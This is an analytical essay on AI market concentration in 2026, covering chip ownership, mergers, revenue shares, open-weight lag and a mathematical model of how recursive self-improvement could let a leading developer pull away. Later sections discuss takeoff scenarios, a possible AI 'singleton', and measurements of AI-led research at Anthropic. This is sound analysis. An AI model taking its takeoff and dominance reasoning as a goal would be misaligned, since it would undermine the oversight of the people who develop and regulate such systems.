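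But integration can lower prices. Suppose a chip supplier and a model developer each have a monopoly and no running costs. Customers would buy 100 units of the developer's product if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar on the price. A company that owned both businesses would charge $50 and sell 50 units. If they were separate, the supplier would charge the developer $50 per unit and the developer would add $25, so customers would buy only 25 units at $75. A merger would therefore help customers, provided the merged company didn't deny chips to other developers.

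In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93bn and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because everyone who runs a free model needs chips. It has less reason to treat other companies' chips fairly. Korinek and Vipra (2024) list Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm among Hugging Face's investors, along with Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. As the site's owner, Nvidia could make models easier to run on its own chips than on those companies' chips. A rival site could copy the models, since their licences generally allow it, but would find it harder to attract the developers who share their work on Hugging Face.

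In the other acquisition, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor. Cursor let programmers use models from several developers, so it was an example of the services that Korinek and Vipra recommend. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Here an outside supplier decided to cut off a customer that a rival had bought, whereas in the usual account of vertical integration the merged company cuts off its rivals. OpenAI would give up a sales channel, but it would also stop supporting a competitor's product and make it harder for that competitor to learn from the answers of OpenAI's models.

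Programmers who want OpenAI's models would then have to use another tool, perhaps OpenAI's own. One merger may thus lead other companies to keep their models to themselves, making it harder for customers to use several models at once. But SpaceX and OpenAI would still compete for the same programmers, so the merger wouldn't give one firm the whole market.

### Nvidia and rival chips

In the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $96.2 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centres, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). These sales reflect demand for Nvidia's chips, but not how easily customers could switch to others. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip it makes. That share excludes Google's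 AI chips, called TPUs, because they are a different type. Google's internal use of TPUs also generates no sales to compare with Nvidia's. Both figures therefore make Nvidia look harder to replace than it is.

Korinek and Vipra treat Google's chips (TPUs) as an example of integration, while Goldstein and Salib treat them as new competition for Nvidia. Both descriptions are right. A developer that can rent TPUs depends less on Nvidia, but renting them makes it depend on Google, which also sells a competing model. AMD and Intel have less of this conflict of interest. Goldstein and Salib note that both companies are trying to enter the market for frontier AI chips, but take no position on whether Nvidia's dominance will last.

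Some bottlenecks would remain even with more chip designers. Goldstein and Salib also point to the market shares of ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia could lose customers to Google while both still needed the same manufacturer. That manufacturer might take a large share of the profits, but it would have to favour one developer or build models itself to gain a lead in AI.

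### Can open models spread power?

Pluralists often look to open-weight models as a defence against such bottlenecks. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argued publicly about this defence. Baker had said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had suggested that Anthropic might end up as the only private company in the world. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that Douglas called this completely false and that Baker withdrew it. Baker still argued that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few chosen companies and politicians. Douglas answered that even fully open models don't solve inequality if a few well-funded labs hold most of the compute.

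*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), in Fortune, summarises a long post Amodei published on X on 15 August. Amodei writes that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power, because of its scaling laws and not because of regulation. He says open weights help somewhat, but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he means roughly the frontier developers and maybe the hardware providers.

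The argument depends on the difference between having a model and having the servers to run many copies of it. Two organisations can download the same weights for free, but if one has a hundred servers and the other a hundred thousand, the second can run a thousand times as many copies. It can also use its servers to train the next model. The difference hardly matters to a clinic that wants help with its letters, but it could be decisive in a contest, such as a race to find flaws in software before an attacker does.

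Open weights still take one kind of control away from developers. The developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open model, any company with enough servers can offer it, and users unhappy with one company can switch to another. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published six weeks before Amodei's post, Konwinski (2026) describes how researchers criticised Anthropic for altering a model's behaviour without informing users, and Anthropic reversed course. He is most troubled that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Owning more chips than anyone else would not let a company change a model already running on other people's machines.

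Both camps have money at stake. On 24 July, Microsoft led an open letter defending open weights, which had 235 signatories according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia and Amazon, which, like Microsoft, sell the chips or server time that people need to run a free model. Their support fits Amodei's account of where power would move. Anthropic sells access to closed models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejects the accusation that Anthropic wants to shield that business from competition. Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

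Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is harder to reconcile with Amodei's argument because, according to Axios, it approached the performance of American frontier models. China has less access to advanced chips, so its models should be far behind if hardware alone determined performance. Amodei attributes the small gap to distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but never level with it. His explanation implies that hardware limits how many copies of a model someone can run more than it limits how good the model is.

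His argument doesn't point to a single winner either, because several competing companies are among "those with the most compute". As long as they compete, a customer refused by one can turn to another. Hardware could then concentrate power in a handful of companies without giving any of them a lasting lead over the rest.

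## How concentrated is AI in 2026?

In estimates cited by Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's own products took 39 per cent of the world's spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Google was next with 7 per cent. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and several companies have taken turns at having the best model, so OpenAI's lead did not reinforce itself. Ownership of AI chips, however, has become more concentrated, with five companies holding a larger share than they did in early 2024.

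The newest figures differ in quality. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the main numbers. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from unnamed people who know what it told investors, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips and rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how often the top model on that index has changed.

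| Layer | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023 | Median stay at the top of about seven weeks, February 2024 to mid-2026 | The Decoder |
| Revenue | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% of spending, end of 2023 | Anthropic $16.96 billion, OpenAI about $10 billion, July to September 2026 (both unaudited) | Korinek and Vipra; The Tech Portal; The Straits Times |
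| Users | No comparable figure | ChatGPT: about 1.2 billion a week, of whom about 100 million pay | PYMNTS |
| AI compute, by owner | Five companies owned 63%, early 2024 | The same five owned 71%, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner's country | United States at least 63%, early 2024 | United States at least 71%, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | Three months behind the best closed model, October 2025 | Four months behind, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |

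### Who owns the chips

Economists often express a market's concentration as a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each firm's share in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so five equal firms score 2,000, but one firm with 60 per cent and four with 10 per cent each score 4,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The spending shares for the end of 2023 give a score of at least 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470, or at least 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one firm.

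For 2026, chip ownership is the layer with the most usable market-share figures. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres, own 71 per cent of all the compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 per cent, which leaves about 46 per cent for the other four. If those four held equal shares, the five companies would contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154 to the index. With a less even split, such as 18, 12, 11 and 5 per cent, they would contribute 1,239. Ten equal owners of the remaining 29 per cent would add 84. On these assumptions the index is between about 1,240 and 1,320, well below the American threshold.

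The result depends on what counts as one owner. All five companies are American, so if the index treats each country as one owner, the United States contributes at least 71² = 5,041. A single US law could bind all five, and a foreign customer could not avoid it by switching between them.

Epoch AI estimates these shares from company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Another Epoch AI summary puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent at the start of 2024. The share is therefore uncertain by a few percentage points, but both sets of estimates show it rising.

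Owning chips also differs from using them. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its chips between its AI developer DeepMind, other internal work and outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from the hyperscalers. A developer can switch providers as long as there are chips to spare, but switching may be getting harder. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, yet demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, the owners decide whom to serve, and an index of 1,300 understates their power over a customer that needs a very large number of chips at once.

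Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also own shares in it. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, and Anthropic's filings describe both as investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Their stakes give them little control, because a single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote, but the stakes do affect incentives. Google loses money on its investment if it restricts Anthropic's supply of chips, and it gains less than an unconnected rival would by taking Anthropic's customers. The index misses this because it treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated companies.

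### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole market in 2023, which would put Anthropic's share at a little over 1 per cent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $7 billion more than OpenAI. It passed OpenAI within three years, even though OpenAI was the incumbent, with most of the customers, the best-known product and Microsoft's backing.

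The true gap may be smaller than $7 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the two companies record sales through cloud partners differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 in revenue, while OpenAI may record $70. American rules require a company that is going public to have its yearly accounts audited, but not its quarterly ones, so neither company's 2026 figures have been audited.

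OpenAI briefly seemed to be recovering. Its revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, while Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to 47 per cent. Since then, Anthropic has again done better on annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a full year. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

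The concentration index can't be reliably calculated from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. They would score about 5,300 between them, but only because the sum leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, for which there are no comparable figures. User numbers don't give market shares either, because OpenAI's count is mostly of individuals and Anthropic's is of organisations. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of those who use it each week. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from around 1,500 in 2025. The two companies increasingly want the same customers, though, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that businesses already provide most of its revenue.

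It is less clear whether both can last. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but this is mostly not a sign of ruinous competition. $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which arose because the company had become more valuable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than its revenue. If OpenAI's investors lost patience, the market could become more concentrated even though Anthropic roughly covers its costs at today's prices.

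Anthropic has also taken a large risk by committing to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals eleven years of revenue at October's pace. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, which is 86 per cent of a year's revenue at that pace and doesn't include staff pay. A newcomer would need similar commitments to serve as many customers, though not to train one good model.

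### Seventeen changes at the top

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by mid-2026. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

This count tracks models, so the turnover figure rises when a company replaces its own best model, even though no competitor has overtaken it. Companies keep the lead for longer than individual models do. Epoch AI also lists the reasoning models that set records on the index. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, its o1 set another in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore held the record among reasoning models for more than six months, twice as long as either of its two models did.

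Some changes may also be too small to mean much. Epoch's May 2026 table scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2. But the plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 155.8 to 167.5, which includes both other scores. Errors that affect all three models alike would not change their order, so the ranking may be more reliable than this range suggests. Still, a lead of one or two points could reflect the choice of tests.

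Few companies are near the frontier, and Meta is the latest to join them. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described Meta as a latecomer that gave its Llama models away because they could not compete at the frontier. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index and is available only through Meta's servers. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Meta third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is one of the five hyperscalers, so its rise shows that a very rich company can still reach the frontier, but it is little evidence of a start-up's chances. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

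Korinek and Vipra found that 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. This count makes the field look more crowded because GPT-4 was then 20 months old, and many companies can reach an old frontier while only a few compete at the current one. Epoch AI reports that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

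### How closely open-weight models follow

In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Across models released since January 2026, Epoch finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. In October 2025 the figures were three months and 7 points, but the increase is too small to establish a trend.

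The gap in points and the gap in months don't match well. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. Other measurements cover the same range. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Epoch's index shows a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek released its model R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, the best closed model was already 9 points ahead of both.

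This kind of lag measures how long open models took to match an earlier model. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of R1, which took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview on one test. Because o1-preview dates from September 2024, that figure doesn't show how long it would take to catch up with whatever OpenAI had when R1 appeared. The tests may also mislead. Interconnects objects that they use a simple, standard set-up, whereas programmers use models inside tools such as Claude Code, which developers train their models for.

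Even so, the followers have done better than their compute would suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier. If the compute needed to reach a given score halves every eight months, the later date explains a factor of only about 1.6 in the elevenfold gap. The rest could come from Moonshot's own methods, from distillation, or from abilities that GPT-5 gained from its extra compute but the index doesn't measure. The first two explanations support Goldstein and Salib's view that followers can keep up cheaply.

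Open models are further behind in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models.

### Models that only some people may use

Comparisons of released models leave out those that developers have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, although the timing alone does not prove that Mythos found them.

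Konwinski calls this kind of arrangement a "permissioned frontier", in which a few private companies decide who may work with the best models. He argues that universities, whose research made these models possible, have little access to the leading systems. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough compute to work at the frontier, though he concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

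The developer can choose who benefits from a capability only until others match it. In October 2026 Epoch showed that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use security fixes for the Firefox web browser to attack it after the fixes were published but before they were sent to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting access may therefore give chosen partners a head start of months, which is valuable to a software company with flaws to repair, but it cannot keep a capability from others for long if open models remain only months behind.

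### Leapfrogging among a few firms

The 17 lead changes are consistent with both the pluralist claim that no company is coming to dominate the market and the concentration reply that the same few companies keep taking the lead from one another. Suppose two developers each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and every new model is slightly better than the last. The lead changes every seven weeks, although no third company ever reaches the top. If ten developers each released a model every 70 weeks, again seven weeks apart, the lead would change just as often.

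The changes in the lead do count against one premise of the concentration reply, that leads compound. If the leader's advantage grew with every generation, its rivals' new models would eventually stop overtaking it, which had not happened by mid-2026. But two companies can compete hard for the lead while everyone else depends on them, and both might rent their chips from the same company and be subject to the same government.

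Past turnover is also a poor guide if the source of progress changes, for instance because AI takes over more of the research. A lead could then start to compound, even though earlier leads did not. An early sign would be a company staying in first place after its rivals had released two or three new models in a row.

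## Does a lead grow when AI does AI research?

If AI takes over the work of AI researchers, the developer with the best model also has the best researcher and can use it to make the next model. Writers on AI call this feedback recursive improvement, or recursive self-improvement.

They disagree about how strong the feedback must be for the term to apply. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers observe that some people use the term for any such feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the full version for AI that can build its own successor. A lead could grow long before AI reached that point if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

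### Two developers on the same path

Let A be the capability of a developer's best AI, measured for instance in effective compute, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × Aʳ.

The constant k covers everything other than the AI's own capability, such as staff and chips. The exponent r measures the feedback. If r is 0, better AI doesn't change the pace of research. If r is 1, AI that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast, and capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

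Suppose that a follower takes the same path T months later, so it always stays T months behind. When r is 1, the ratio between the two capabilities also stays constant, and its size depends on how many doublings fit into the lead. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 2⁴, or 16, times as capable if it doubles every month.

For any other value of r, the leader's capability L and the follower's capability F obey

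L¹⁻ʳ − F¹⁻ʳ = (1 − r) × k × T.

The right-hand side is constant, so the difference between the two terms on the left is fixed. If r is 0.5, those terms are square roots. As they grow, the difference shrinks relative to them, and the ratio of L to F falls towards one. If r is above 1, both terms shrink towards zero as capability grows, so the difference grows relative to them and the ratio rises without limit.

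The table shows how many times more capable the leader is, if it is four months ahead and starts out twice as capable.

| Feedback | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| r = 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| r = 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 65 |

In the bottom row, the leader's capability becomes infinite after about four years and eight months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. But an r only slightly above 1 is enough to turn a modest lead into an enormous one, and for the first two years it would be hard to tell from an r of exactly 1.

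The size of the ratio also depends on whether it compares effective compute or performance. Under the power law that Goldstein and Salib describe, if doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times the effective compute, a 16-fold lead in effective compute makes the leader's model only about 32 per cent better. Measuring performance makes every ratio smaller, but it doesn't affect whether the ratio shrinks, stays constant or grows.

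### Rented models, secrets and unequal compute

If the leader sells access to its best model, a real follower's researchers can use it too instead of relying on their own AI. Suppose the leader starts at 2, the follower starts at 1, and both then progress at the same speed. The gap stays at 1, so when the leader reaches 100, the follower is at 99. The ratio between them falls towards 1 whatever the value of r.

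A leader can prevent this by keeping each new model to itself for a while. If it waits two months before selling access, the follower works with a two-month-old model, and its lag shrinks from four months towards two. With capability doubling every four months, the leader ends up about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the leader waits more than four months, the follower's own model is at least as good as the one on sale, so renting brings no benefit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. A company's lead may therefore depend as much on how long it withholds its models as on how quickly it builds them.

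Unequal compute can make even the time lead grow. Suppose r is 1 and two developers start with equal capability, but the one with more compute doubles its capability every four months and the other every five. After 20 months the first is twice as capable and four months ahead. After 40 months it is four times as capable and eight months ahead. A follower with a smaller budget can keep a constant lag if its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's, but in this example the leader's extra compute makes its capability grow faster. Weaker feedback limits the leader's advantage in capability. If r is 0.5 and the leader's k is 25 per cent higher, that advantage levels off at about 56 per cent.

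Developers already use large amounts of compute as research labour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) discusses, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to $600 by late August. At $600 a day, a company would spend $150,000 per person over 250 working days, and a company with little money could not afford that for each member of its staff.

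### Which developer tries harder?

Developers choose how much to spend on research, and how much they stand to gain depends partly on their position in the race. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the leader or the laggard works harder when two firms compete over time and luck also affects the result. They found that several forces affect the outcome, and that the competition tends to move toward whichever position gives the two firms greater combined payoffs.

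Suppose the next round of a contest between two AI developers will leave them either level or far apart. If they are level, a price war limits each to $3 billion in profit. If they are far apart, the leader earns $10 billion and the follower earns nothing. The leader therefore gains $7 billion by pulling away, while the follower gains only $3 billion by catching up, so the leader has reason to spend more than the follower. The $4 billion difference between those gains equals the difference in combined profit, which is $10 billion when they are far apart and $6 billion when they are level. Economists call the resulting tendency for a leader to pull away "increasing dominance."

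The incentive reverses if two evenly matched developers earn more in total than a leader and a distant follower. Suppose customers use the two developers' models for different work, and each developer earns $6 billion when they are level. When they are far apart, the leader earns $10 billion and the follower $1 billion. The follower then gains $5 billion by catching up, while the leader gains only $4 billion by pulling away. So whether customers treat frontier models as close substitutes affects who will try hardest to win, as well as how many developers can survive.

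A leader that tries harder improves its odds of staying ahead, but it can still be overtaken. OpenAI had more to lose than Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic still overtook it in revenue. Trying harder also takes money, and a follower with patient investors can outspend a leader whose investors have lost confidence.

### Millidge's doubts about a singleton

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge argues that a leader can turn self-improvement into dominance only if its capability doubles much faster than its rivals can catch up. Early theories of an AI takeoff put the doubling time at seconds or hours, because they assumed an AI could think at the speed of a computer chip. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and Millidge says training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A leader four months ahead might finish one round of improvement before its rivals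 finished theirs.

His suspicion that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns amounts to a value of r below 1. Part of his evidence comes from scaling laws, under which developers have to double training resources for each further equal reduction in a model's error. He also cites the history of algorithms, which seem to have improved at a roughly steady rate while the field grew rapidly, so keeping up the same pace took more and more research. Hardware is a further limit, because people need months or years to build data centres and power supplies, however clever the AI is.

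His argument about slow rounds works when r is 1. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. But slow rounds limit only how many rounds ahead a leader can be, so if one four-month round multiplied capability by 16, a leader one round ahead would be 16 times as capable.

Millidge applies the argument to stronger feedback too, and expects the gap to stay constant if every developer improves at the same rate. In the model, that expectation fails when r is above 1. The doubling time then keeps shrinking, so the same lead in time covers one doubling at first, then two, then four. The lead would become overwhelming unless a physical limit, such as the time it takes to train a model, stopped the shrinking first.

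Diminishing returns would be a better safeguard, but Millidge calls his evidence for them circumstantial, and he leans only weakly against very fast self-improvement. He cites Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, as a case where returns did not diminish this way. He also allows that an AI might learn new skills while it works, or improve the software around it, without waiting for a new training run. A larger AI might also slowly win more resources than a smaller one without a sudden breakthrough, although he expects smaller AIs to form coalitions against it.

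### How strong is the feedback?

Scaling laws don't tell anyone how much a better model speeds up research, although r depends on that too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into parts that AI companies could measure. They ask when AI would produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if staff and compute stay fixed. This is the case of r above 1. In their simplest estimate it requires

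return on research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return on research is growth in the efficiency of training methods divided by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. For the product to reach 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

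Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, whereas the threshold of 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own.

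They think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Research effort also rises less than engineers' speed, because experiments need compute too. Each correction would put the feedback further below the threshold. But the 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point may have varied. If the first ten points had made no difference and the last six had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have brought a 26 per cent gain. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has probably been rising, so the average is a poor guide to the next model.

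Strong feedback might also run out. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's compute use by a factor of a thousand, the run still needs about 50 units, half the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call this limited gain a growth spurt. The first developer to go through it becomes up to twice as efficient, then loses that advantage when its rival goes through the same spurt four months later. AI might also become very good at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code faster, without improving much at messier work. A leader could then be far ahead in research on algorithms but only slightly ahead in the products it sells.

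Another loop forms when revenue from a better model pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this is "self-evidently already occurring" within AI companies, but they leave it out of their estimate because larger economic loops take longer. It may affect the gap between competitors more than the research loop does, because two developers can use the same research method at once, while a customer's dollar goes to only one of them. A leader that wins customers could therefore raise its own k and lower the follower's, which would lengthen its lead even if r is below 1. Outside investors can break this loop by paying for the follower's chips.

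### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic's own index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI leading the work, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent and worked fully autonomously on none.

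Anthropic drew these figures from about 15,000 tasks in its July records, sorted into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how the staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because Claude models were judging Claude's own role, a consistent bias in its favour would raise the total.

Even an accurate share does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

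Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. As summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. Its September safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

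A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review that drew on internal data and interviews with staff, produced a higher figure. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It said most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

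We can't tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. In the model, the growth rate is k × Aʳ⁻¹. If capability rose tenfold and k stayed the same, a doubled growth rate would mean that r was about 1.3, because 10 to the power 0.3 is 2. But k probably rose too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If Anthropic also ran many more agents, part of its speed-up came from having more copies, not more capable ones. A company can't repeat that 100-fold increase once its agents use more than 1 per cent of its research compute.

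More detailed figures on research spending would help to separate these causes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how much of that spending goes to capital instead of people. Without such data, outsiders may not recognise an acceleration until it is well under way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

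How much the gap between developers grows depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a four-month lead is worth a factor of 2 at the old pace. If the follower doubles its pace four months after the leader does, the lead grows to a factor of 4 (about 2.5 to 8 across METR's plausible range) and stays there. If the follower never speeds up, the lead reaches a factor of 16 within a year of the leader's acceleration. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, but OpenAI's spending on agents suggests that it is trying to speed up in the same way.

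### What a follower can find out

Anthropic is trying to keep its methods from followers. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the information is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. So even a developer that wants the whole industry to slow down has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to do things that lengthen its lead.

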